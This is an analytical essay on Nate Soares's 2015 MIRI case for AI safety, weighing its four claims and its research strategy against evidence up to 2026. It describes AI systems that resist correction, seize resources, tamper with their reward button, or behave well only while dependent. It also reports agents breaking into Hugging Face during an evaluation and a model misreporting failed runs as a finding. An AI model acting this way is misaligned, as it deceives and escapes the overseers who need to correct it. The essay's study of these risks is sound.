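# Nate Soares's 2015 case for AI safety and for MIRI: its claims, its plans and how they held up

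## The 2015 fundraiser and the posts that made the case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for the argument that machines more intelligent than people will be dangerous unless researchers first learn how to make them safe. In July 2015 its new executive director, Nate Soares, opened a six-week fundraiser and used it to explain that argument to donors in a series of blog posts. He published the central post, *Four Background Claims*, on 24 July. Its four premises are that people have a general kind of intelligence, that AI systems could come to have far more of it, that such systems would shape the future through their decisions, and that the systems would not be beneficial by default. MIRI later made the case again from somewhat different premises on an unsigned web page, *Why AI Safety?*, whose title makes it easy to mistake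 for the original.

### The terms

Soares uses "general intelligence" to mean the human ability to solve problems and achieve goals across very different domains, which lets one species do physics, surgery and software engineering. He gave no formal definition because, he said, anyone who had an exact one would be better able to program it. Soares (2015) was more offhand in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give where their money does most good. He called intelligence a vague notion and pointed to people's capacity to acquire skills, invent science and deliberate, rather than their capacity to carry things. The term covers only problem-solving, so a machine could have general intelligence in this sense without consciousness or feelings.

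A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than any human at reasoning, planning and science. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Until shortly before 2015, MIRI usually called this aim "Friendly AI". MIRI's research agenda, as excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, divided alignment into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve a first version that will certainly contain mistakes.

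Each AI system in 2015 could do only a narrow range of tasks. Deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, had within a few years made headway on problems that had long been out of reach, such as image recognition. There had been less progress on conversation, and in July 2015 Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach* that natural-language processing was nowhere near solved in practice.

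### MIRI and its field before the fundraiser

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2015 it had given up trying to build one and instead did mathematical research on how such a system ought to reason. Its research team had three people, with two more due to start late that summer.

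The field around it was hardly larger. In a profile titled "Why MIRI?" (MIRI, 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, guessed that fewer than five people in the world worked full time on Friendly AI. Soares gave the same figure for the middle of 2014. The number depends on what MIRI counted as Friendly AI work, but even a generous definition would have left a tiny group.

In the summer of 2014 Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how machines might surpass human intelligence and what that could do to civilisation. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. More important for Soares, people with influence over technology read it. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), which Soares posted ahead of the fundraiser, names Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as readers who cited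 the book, and says Gates was puzzled that some people were not concerned.

Soares put the turning point in January 2015. From 2 to 5 January, the new Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015) page, the organisers admitted no press and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission. The guests included the presidents of two of the main scientific bodies in AI, staff from Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Soares had expected to spend the conference answering people who thought concern about AI safety was misplaced, but he wrote that he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities that drew heavily on MIRI's papers.

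Days later, on 15 January, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Musk was an adviser, announced that he would give $10 million for research grants. According to CSER (2015), most of it would go to technical work on AI and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

Soares was writing for donors, so he had good reason to describe a growing field. A second funder's account broadly supports his, with some qualifications. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, followed the competition closely. Nearly 300 teams applied for about $6 million. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000, which brought the number of projects to 37. It called the competition the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. But the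 winners also included a study of AI's economic effects and a project on human control of weapons, so not all of the new money went to alignment as MIRI understood it. Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the projects. It suspected that pressure to keep budgets low had deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions.

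MIRI won $299,310 in the competition, according to its 1 July announcement, *Grants and fundraisers*. Of this, $250,000 was for three years of research on its agenda, and the rest went to AI Impacts, a project that gathered evidence on how AI might develop. MIRI researchers were also involved in two grants to other institutions.

### The change of director

Muehlhauser had run MIRI since 2011. He had taken the job somewhat reluctantly because he preferred research, and on 6 May 2015 he announced that he was leaving to do research at GiveWell. The board unanimously backed Soares to succeed him, and Soares took over on 1 June.

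Soares rose quickly at MIRI. MIRI told its supporters that he was still a Google employee when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and that he received a job offer soon afterwards. In a little over a year as a research fellow he wrote a dozen papers, about half of them as main author, and six went into the technical agenda that MIRI took to Puerto Rico. He had therefore written much of the research programme for which he was raising money in July. He said that growing the research team was one of his top priorities. MIRI had already begun a series of six summer workshops and was preparing a fellowship programme to find recruits.

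Soares thought that more than mathematics would be needed. On 11 June, ten days into the job, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him which part of reducing existential risk people most neglected. He named policy work and international coordination. Somebody has to make sure that the system that gets built is an aligned one, he argued, and an arms race between countries would make that much harder. MIRI itself planned to stay with technical research.

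### How the posts divide the argument

MIRI (2015) launched the fundraiser on 17 July with a timetable that eventually listed thirteen explanatory posts, dated from 1 July to 28 August. Some cover what MIRI would do at each level of funding. Three present the general case, and they were not published in logical order.

*Four Background Claims* argues that, if its premises hold, the arrival of machines smarter than people will go either very well or very badly, depending on work that nobody has yet done. That alone gives donors no reason to fund research, which might be useless if nobody can study a machine that does not exist. In *MIRI's Approach*, posted three days later, Soares argues that researchers can already find and work on some problems, namely those they could not solve even if the task were far simpler than it is. In MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, posted on 20 July, before the other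 two, he had argued against waiting for the field to mature before donating. He expected large funders to arrive within a few years, and he feared that without early work on long-term risk the new interest would go into nearer problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars. By this reasoning, money given at once would achieve more than money given later.

The case for donating that summer depends on all three arguments, but they don't show that the money should go to MIRI in particular. Two posts in August addressed that question. In an index of the series, MIRI describes one of them as addressed to people who lack the technical knowledge to judge its research for themselves, which must have included most donors.

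### What Soares took from earlier MIRI statements, and what he left out

Soares offered his four claims as an attempt to make explicit what lay in the background whenever he called MIRI's mission critically important, and he pointed readers to two earlier statements. One was Muehlhauser's "Why MIRI?". The other was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had derived the institute's strategy from five theses. They appear in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013):

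- A sufficiently smart AI could improve itself, or get hold of more hardware, fast enough to reach a very high level of intelligence in a short time.
- Almost any goal can go together with great intelligence.
- Most goals give an agent reason to want the same things, such as matter and energy.
- Human values take a great deal of information to describe.
- A goal system that gets those values 90% right does not secure 90% of what people care about.

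Yudkowsky concluded that foundational research should start as early as possible, and that a careful project would need some advantage over careless ones to finish first.

Muehlhauser began with the ethical argument that future people vastly outnumber those now alive, so what matters most is the path civilisation takes over millions of years. He argued that smarter-than-human AI is the most powerful means of influencing that path, and that research on the problem was tractable, urgent and uncrowded.

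Soares's case relies on fewer assumptions than Yudkowsky's or Muehlhauser's. He replaced the arithmetic about future generations with the remark that the future matters. He treated rapid self-improvement, Yudkowsky's first thesis, as one of several ways a machine might get ahead of people, and he dropped the idea of a careful project that must win a race. Someone who doubts that software can rewrite itself into a superintelligence, or who cares mainly about people already alive, could reject much of what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser wrote and still accept all four of Soares's claims. He also set out rival views under each claim, with a short reply, which neither of them had done.

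### The later page and its premises

*Why AI Safety?* has no listed date or author. It includes Ilya Sutskever among the researchers who had voiced concern and gives his affiliation as OpenAI, which its founders announced only in December 2015. MIRI lists the page in its index as an overview post from 2016.

Judging by its wording, *Why AI Safety?* most likely dates from the last three months of 2016. In early October of that year, MIRI put a more detailed version of its 2016 fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum (*October 2016 Newsletter*, 2016). *MIRI AMA plus updates* (2016), a notice from the same week, names Soares as the person who posted it. The notice also says that parts of the appeal cover topics MIRI had not yet discussed in much detail. It quotes the start of one such part, in which Soares asks the reader to imagine the space of all possible smarter-than-human systems,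 and the same passage appears in *Why AI Safety?*. Much of the unsigned page, including the four premises, is Soares's October text with "we" in place of "I", so the page is largely his own second attempt at the case.

On 28 July 2015, four days after *Four Background Claims*, Soares posted his appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. It included a short case in three points, which resembles the 2016 page more than the earlier post.

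| Subject | *Four Background Claims*, 24 July 2015 | Soares, forum appeal, 28 July 2015 | *Why AI Safety?*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have general intelligence | Claim 1 | Rough description only | Definition ahead of the premises |
| Machines could far surpass people | Claim 2 | Point 2 | Premise 3 |
| Such machines could prevail over people | Claim 3 | Point 2 | Premise 3 |
| Their goals will miss what people want | Claim 4 | Point 1 | Premise 1 |
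| The mismatch would be catastrophic | Claim 4 | Point 2 | Premise 2 |
| Timing | Remarks in passing | Point 3: superintelligence may follow soon after human-level AI | Premise 4: the date is hard to predict, and progress will probably speed up near the end |

General intelligence was no longer one of the premises, but the page opens by defining it, and the rest depends on it. In July 2015 Soares had mentioned that human-level AI would probably come within a century, and he left the reasons for starting early to a separate post in August. By 2016 uncertainty about when it would arrive ("15 years away, or 150 years") had become part of the core case.

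Splitting the worry about goals into two claims improves on "won't be beneficial by default," which combines them. The first claim is that an assigned task rarely captures everything the person assigning it wants, and anyone who has given instructions to a contractor will grant that. The second claim, that this gap leads to catastrophe, is much stronger, and many people who accept the first deny it.

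The merger in premise 3 loses a warning that Soares gave in 2015. He treated the power of intelligent machines as a separate claim then, and told readers that the most uncertain point on his list was whether an AI system could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. He still expected that it could. The 2016 page mentions the advantage only in a subordinate clause, as the likely result of greater intelligence.

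## The four claims about machine intelligence, tested one by one

### Claim 1: people have general intelligence

Soares's first claim, in his post for MIRI, is that people have general intelligence, which he calls "a very general ability". He contrasts this with the view that the mind is a set of special-purpose modules. On that view, computers will keep getting better at narrow tasks such as chess or driving but will never become general, because there is no generality to acquire. Soares attributes versions of this view to Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked in AI research. Soares finds it implausible because people so readily master subjects their ancestors never met. He says general intelligence presumably consists of several faculties, but together they make people much more versatile than chimpanzees.

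Hanson answers the point about mastery in a list of arguments quoted by Muehlhauser, where he says that people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors. For example, a cheap calculator does long multiplication better than people can in their heads. He also thinks that many modules contribute to each task, which would explain why someone who does well on one kind of test tends to do well on others. Ten days after Soares's post, MIRI (2015) made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, describing the human ability to make scientific and technological progress as "fairly general".

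Soares used the claim to argue that if some key part of general intelligence evolved in the few million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, there may be a "relatively short list of key insights" that would let engineers build it. Hanson instead thinks people beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that culture plausibly has a threshold. Once a species passes on a little more knowledge than it loses, knowledge accumulates, so a small difference in brains can produce an enormous difference in results. If he is right, the gap between people and chimpanzees is poor evidence that an intelligent individual is easy to design.

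The inference also covers only the last stage, from something like a chimpanzee to a person. Soares saw this problem and pointed to dolphins, whose fairly intelligent behaviour suggests that the building blocks of intelligence already existed in the mouse-sized ancestor they share with people. He doubted that replicating a mouse's intelligence would take centuries when AI was advancing so fast. But this argument relies on recent progress in AI, so the evolutionary dates add little to it.

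Companies build today's leading systems by training a large network on an enormous amount of text, then training it further on tasks and on judgements of its answers. A single such network can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. This is strong evidence against the modules view as Soares describes it, which implied that computers would never become general enough to be much more useful. It is also evidence against Hanson's forecast, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI is at least a century away. He also says there that he sees nothing special about the current boom.

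The systems are better at some tasks than others, but not in a way that supports the modules view. On an index that combines many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Both models are strong in both fields, and a person can also be better at mathematics than at programming. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, describes this unevenness by calling Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

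Soares's conclusion that engineers could build general systems without waiting centuries has held up, but his reason for it has not fared as well. He expected people to "comprehend" intelligence and then program it. The main techniques might fit on a short list, but they are ways of training systems, and engineers achieved generality without that comprehension. They did so by training networks on the written record of human culture, which fits Hanson's account of human success at least as well as Soares's.

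### Claim 2: machines could go much further

Soares's second claim is that "AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans". He answers three rival views, one of which is that brains do something no computer can replicate. Soares replies that brains are physical systems, so a computer could in principle reproduce what they do, provided that certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold. The thesis is roughly that a computer can calculate anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Consciousness would matter only if solving problems required it.

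Soares answers those who think programmers will need centuries to work out the algorithms of intelligence by repeating the evolutionary argument that the genus *Homo* is only 2.8 million years old. The remaining view is that people are already close to the physical limit of intelligence, which he would find as surprising as aeroplanes being unable to outfly birds. Physics seems to allow a simulated brain to run thousands of times faster than a living one. Fast thinkers might still have to wait for slow experiments, but he expects a team running a thousand times faster to speed up many of those experiments and invent better tools.

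A more serious difficulty is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. A machine could be far better than people at one kind of thinking and worse at another. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, MIRI says that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise in machine intelligence treats intelligence as one well-defined number only in toy models. That may be so, but it leaves open which abilities will advance quickly and which will lag, and in November 2026 machines' strongest abilities were far ahead of their weakest.

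On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

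Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports finding no errors in his own checks, which also covered an extension of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and its central inequality still depended on thirteen statements it does not prove. Alpöge steered much of the work, but generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis without a machine's help.

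Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on Epoch's own office work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

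An earlier round helps to explain the failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65% still counts as a failure because a person has to find and repair mistakes like this one.

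Much of the contrast with mathematics probably arises because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try, so the test leaves out some of what models can do. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% between reports published about three weeks apart. Soares claimed only that machines could surpass people, and in parts of mathematics there is now good reason to think they can. But the evidence doesn't fit the idea of a single human level that a machine passes in every subject at once.

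### Claim 3: their decisions will shape the future

"If we create highly intelligent AI systems, their decisions will shape the future," Soares writes. People used intelligence to fill the world with refrigerators, cars and cities, and he expects more intelligent systems to have even more control over their surroundings. The rival view is that no machine could ever out-compete humanity as a whole, so AI systems would have to work with people and join the economy.

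Soares partly agreed, and used an imaginary stamp collector to show where he disagreed. An AI system built to collect stamps would probably begin by earning money to buy them. If it then gained a large technological lead, it might, in an extreme case, develop nanomachines and turn as much matter as possible into stamps, including dirt, money and people. A selfish agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. So the question is whether a machine could ever get a decisive advantage, which was the point Soares was least certain about. In support of the idea, he argued that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals and that people coordinate slowly. A machine that did science better than people might also copy itself, improve its own software or manipulate people.

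The stamp story leaves out the steps at which someone might stop the machine. The machine would have to buy equipment, occupy buildings and use a lot of energy without anyone asking why, and a long plan can fail at any stage. More generally, Hanson sees no plausible way for one project with a tiny share of the world's resources to improve its software faster than everyone else combined, because he thinks a capable system consists of a great many separate improvements.

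In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. Since trade can benefit both sides, he thinks people might well end up better off. This is a real alternative to the stamp collector, but Soares's condition applies to it too. Trade is not enough to keep the peace if AI systems can gain more by taking, so Barnett's future depends on institutions that remain strong enough to deter them from theft.

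Hanson and Barnett could both accept the claim as Soares words it at the head of his section. Barnett envisions AI systems that own property and make decisions that shape the future. Hanson goes further, and Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, with rulers unlikely to be much like us. Both dispute a much stronger claim, that AI will seize power suddenly.

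The most relevant recent evidence is about AI that helps build AI, since a machine that sped up its own development might get far ahead of its rivals. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. After extensive testing, the newsletter's own testers judged it a fully capable AI engineer. AI can therefore do a substantial part of AI development.

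That does not show how much faster research as a whole is going, because engineering is only part of it and mistakes like the botched pilot experiment at Epoch waste researchers' time. Nor does it show that one developer is pulling ahead. On the overall index that Lee reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. If every leading company gets a similar boost, AI could advance very quickly without any one system gaining a decisive advantage. People could still lose control to many such systems together, but Soares's stamp collector example does not cover that case because it involves a single machine.

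### Claim 4: good results will take extra work

Soares's last claim is that "Highly intelligent AI systems won't be beneficial by default". He argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out what people want but wouldn't necessarily do it. He is answering the hopeful view that people have become more peaceful and tolerant as they became smarter, so a smarter AI would understand our values better and act on them better.

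Soares describes a machine in which one part predicts the results of possible actions and another ranks those results. Suppose its programmers have told it to bring about a world in which it predicts that cancer is cured. It will change that goal only if it predicts that the change would help cure cancer. The quickest way to cure cancer might be to kidnap people for experiments and resist anyone who tried to alter the machine. A medical researcher would add a rule against kidnapping, but Soares argues that understanding the researcher would not make the machine adopt that rule.

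He sums this up as "computers do exactly what you programmed them to do". For a trained network, this is true only in the trivial sense that the computer carries out the arithmetic correctly. Nobody wrote down the behaviour that training produces.

Soares wrote that anyone who wants compassion in a machine has to program it in. Models trained on human writing weaken that part of his case, because they can respond considerately without anyone having written compassion as code. But training also strengthens his case in another respect, because a network might learn to pursue something that none of its designers specified. Even a perfect description of what people want would not then guarantee good behaviour.

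### Barnett's dispute with MIRI

In 2023 the success of language models led to an argument about whether MIRI had misjudged the problem. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023), published on the discussion site LessWrong, is about what Barnett calls value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values. A machine might understand them and still lie about them or keep silent, so understanding alone would not supply the function.

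Barnett argued that MIRI had expected this task to be hard. He quoted a paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which follows its instructions literally and floods the room, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. However, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, usually did what its users meant and could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett claimed that one of two problems MIRI had considered difficult was turning out to be easier, and that MIRI should therefore become more optimistic about alignment. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

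Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people's judgements. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them hard to put into a machine's preferences, and that a machine can predict what people would approve of without having that as its goal. He added that the preferences he would most like a machine to have, such as limiting its own impact, are not part of everyday human life. Another commenter objected that people write about such ideas, so a model can learn them from text.

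In the same discussion, Soares pointed to the abstract of his value learning paper, where he had written that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also denied that sensible answers to moral questions solve the harder part of specification, which is finding concepts that remain good guides when a very powerful system pursues them. Rob Bensinger, then also at MIRI, admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, but he still wanted to know exactly how it would help anyone control a superintelligence. One answer in the thread was that developers could make a system reason in text that people can read.

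Barnett seems right that his opponents had treated specification as a substantial problem, though they also seem right that solving it would leave the larger problem unsolved. His argument counts most against MIRI's later page, which said that teaching AI systems every detail of our collective values would take an enormous effort over several generations. Language models learned a great deal of that detail from text within a few years. The argument counts less against the 2015 post, because Soares had already conceded that machines would understand us. But it does weaken the cancer example, since a current model asked to help cure cancer would not normally take the request as permission to kidnap anyone.

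### Behaviour in 2026

Whether a system will act on what it understands is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents able to do this could presumably also recognise that the platform's owners would object. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, describes large improvements in understanding what users intend and in restraining the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also designed a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. Developers can evidently train models to behave better once they have recognised a failure, but a test based on a past incident is less useful for finding new kinds of failure.

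Better behaviour after such training does not refute Soares, because by "default" he meant what happens if developers improve only their systems' capabilities, and they now do more than that. But companies have a commercial reason to build models that follow instructions, so they would do some of this extra work even without any concern about superintelligence. If we treat all such work as a departure from the default, almost no evidence could count against his claim. It is more useful to ask whether the work companies would do anyway will be enough for much more capable systems, but the post gives no way to estimate that.

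### From the four claims to the final choice

Soares's conclusion that superintelligence will turn out either extremely well or extremely badly does not follow from the four claims. AI systems might speed up medicine, put many people out of work, make a few companies very powerful and cause some serious accidents. Such a future would be consistent with all his claims about intelligence, influence and defaults, but neither extremely good nor extremely bad.

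To rule out mixed outcomes, Soares has to show that an AI system would gain a decisive advantage, which is the part of his case he trusted least. He also has to show why a system whose goals are somewhat wrong would do enormous harm. MIRI's later page lists this as a separate premise, and Stuart Russell has explained the mechanism. When a system optimises something that depends on only some features of the world, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other features, the result can be terrible. Russell's explanation applies to a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. It is not clear that today's language models do this, though future systems might.

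The word "intelligent" also refers to different abilities at different points in the argument. The best evidence for claim 2 comes from mathematics. To gain a decisive advantage, a machine would also need to be good at strategy, persuading people and getting things built, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of those skills. Even someone who gave each of the four claims a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together only about 66%. The final choice also depends on further premises.

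Donors could find the argument persuasive without accepting that final choice. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a one in ten chance of happening could still think research to prevent it was well worth funding.

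## MIRI's research strategy and what became of it

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares explained that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". For instance, MIRI imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. If nobody can write the program even then, faster computers won't help, and some basic idea must be missing.

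Soares calls a problem solved in principle when someone knows how to write a program that would solve it given unlimited computing power. Most AI research, including deep learning, looks for practical ways to do things that people can already do in principle. MIRI wanted problems that nobody could solve even in principle, and it kept those that passed three filters:

- Tractable: mathematicians can make progress on the problem now.
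- Uncrowded: ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it along the way.
- Critical: people must solve it themselves before they can safely hand it to a machine.

The critical filter needs explaining, since a clever enough machine could presumably do research too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that an automated engineer with poor vision could still write good vision software. Asking a machine that reasons unreliably to work out what reliable reasoning is would be much riskier. The remaining problems made up agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should model the world, make decisions and trust its own reasoning.

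### The diamond example

Soares illustrates the method with a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Its programmer wants as much diamond as possible and doesn't care how the computer makes it. The goal even has an exact definition, since diamond consists of carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds to four others. Roughly, the program has to do three things:

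1. Build a model of the world from its sensor readings.
2. Predict what would happen under each plan it could follow.
3. Find the predicted future with the most diamond and carry out the plan that leads to it.

A brute-force method for building models already exists. The computer goes through every program up to some length and treats each as a guess about what is producing its sensor readings. It discards the programs that have predicted wrongly and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain, typically halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

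The surviving programs may predict sensor readings extremely well, but each is a black box that outputs only ones and zeros, with nothing inside labeled "carbon". Two programs might produce the same readings even though one simulates every atom and the other doesn't represent atoms at all. The computer therefore has no general way to find the diamond in a predicted future and measure it. It could look for the readings that usually accompany diamond, but a photograph of a diamond held up to the camera might produce those too.

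The goal would also have to keep referring to carbon atoms as the computer learned more physics. The computer might replace its model of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later with one of quantum fields. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. The task is to take a goal stated in one set of concepts and find the matching things in a world-model that may use different ones.

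A reward signal avoids the difficulty. Suppose a supervisor presses a button whenever the computer seems to have made diamond. The programmers built the button, so they can specify its signal by hand, and the computer only has to pick the plan for which its surviving programs predict the most reward. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way.

But the computer now has a different goal. If it can seize the button and hold it down, it will get more reward than by making diamond. Punishing it for tampering may only teach it to placate its programmers until it is strong enough to ignore them. A supervisor also can't reliably reward work too difficult for them to judge.

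This was a real gap in the theory, but engineers did not necessarily have to close it. People look for diamonds without a formal solution to ontology identification. Soares himself says they start with familiar objects such as rocks and learn about atoms later. So he also needed the premise that such informal competence would be too unreliable in a machine far more powerful than its makers.

### The precedents

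Soares used an experiment from 2002 to show why testing alone would not be enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design did not use the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio signals would not have revealed this.

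The experiment is a good warning about tests but weaker support for agent foundations. To foresee the result, someone had to know that circuit tracks can pick up radio signals, and they would not have learned that from a theory of ideal search. MIRI had also posted the essay on LessWrong, where a reader asked why MIRI's papers cited this experiment so often. Soares replied that it was the first example that came to mind, then named two others from the 1990s.

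Soares's case for theory relies more on the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but moves in chess do not. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching through all possible continuations. No real computer could complete that search, but Soares argues that nobody was ready to write a practical program without the idea of a tree of moves. He counts forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

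Chess was an easier case than the diamond example, because the rules defined winning and the program could read the position directly. Shannon had to find a method for reaching a goal that a computer could recognise, whereas the difficulty in the diamond example is recognising the goal.

Probability theory is a closer match. Soares writes that people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes for centuries, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Designers now use it in AI systems that have little else in common. But insurers and gamblers had used probability profitably long before Kolmogorov, and Soares concedes that neural-network researchers could probably have gotten quite far without a formal theory of it.

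All these precedents are successes. Soares says many people who set out to lay foundations for a new field have succeeded, but he doesn't count those who failed or whose theories nobody used. A fair test would include every attempt to work out a technology's theory before the technology existed. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, looked in 2017 for cases in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone fix or design an AI system, and found none. The most he could report for AIXI, which was among the work most similar to MIRI's, was that two accomplished researchers had found it a useful source of inspiration.

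A disagreement on LessWrong shows how much the choice of example matters. Soares cited the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from ad hoc, hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic networks that replaced a whole class of these systems. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, replied that Pearl's networks had quickly taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In vision, speech and robotics, he wrote, hand-written systems had lasted for decades, and neural networks were only then replacing most of them. Soares himself said that neural networks still lacked good theoretical foundations.

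Soares and Fallenstein had already admitted that application often comes before theory, but they argued that theory should come first for superintelligence because mistakes could be catastrophic. They may be right, but the precedents can't show that anyone would wait for the theory.

### The claim about architecture

Soares's boldest claim was that MIRI's results would help "no matter what architecture early intelligent machines take on", and however long they took to arrive. He reasoned that every intelligent machine has to cope with uncertainty, so a better theory of uncertainty should help whoever designs one.

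This supports only a modest version of the claim. A theory can hold for every machine without helping an engineer repair a particular one. Donors needed to believe that the people who built the first powerful systems would be able to use MIRI's results.

Cannell doubted this because he expected intelligent machines to consist of approximations too complicated for formal analysis. He thought developers would have to establish safety by experiment, and he suggested raising populations of childlike AI systems in simulated worlds and keeping the designs that behaved best. Other commenters replied that a machine that still depends on people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals, so its behavior in the simulation would be poor evidence of how it would behave later. That is a serious objection to relying on experiments, but it doesn't make the theory easier to apply.

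Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited computing power directed attention to the wrong problem. A machine with unlimited power could keep one model of everything, down to the smallest particles, and its programmers would have to find carbon in it. A real machine would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had in the rough ones. The commenter expected ordinary AI researchers to solve the problem in that form, because they would have to in order to build a general intelligence. If that is right, the diamond problem fails MIRI's test that a problem be uncrowded.

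Soares proposed his own test, which was to imagine asking a programmer from the future how an AI system builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and he wondered whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect neural networks, but he thought the programmer would know in detail what their circuits were doing. The quoted answer turned out to be closer to the truth than either man's forecast.

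Few people in the thread expected this. One commenter wrote that nobody sincerely believed deep neural networks were about to produce superintelligence, and a reader in 2025 called the remark deeply ironic.

### The outside reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the four results that were in papers, alongside seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey and another adviser assessed the fifth, which MIRI had not yet written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

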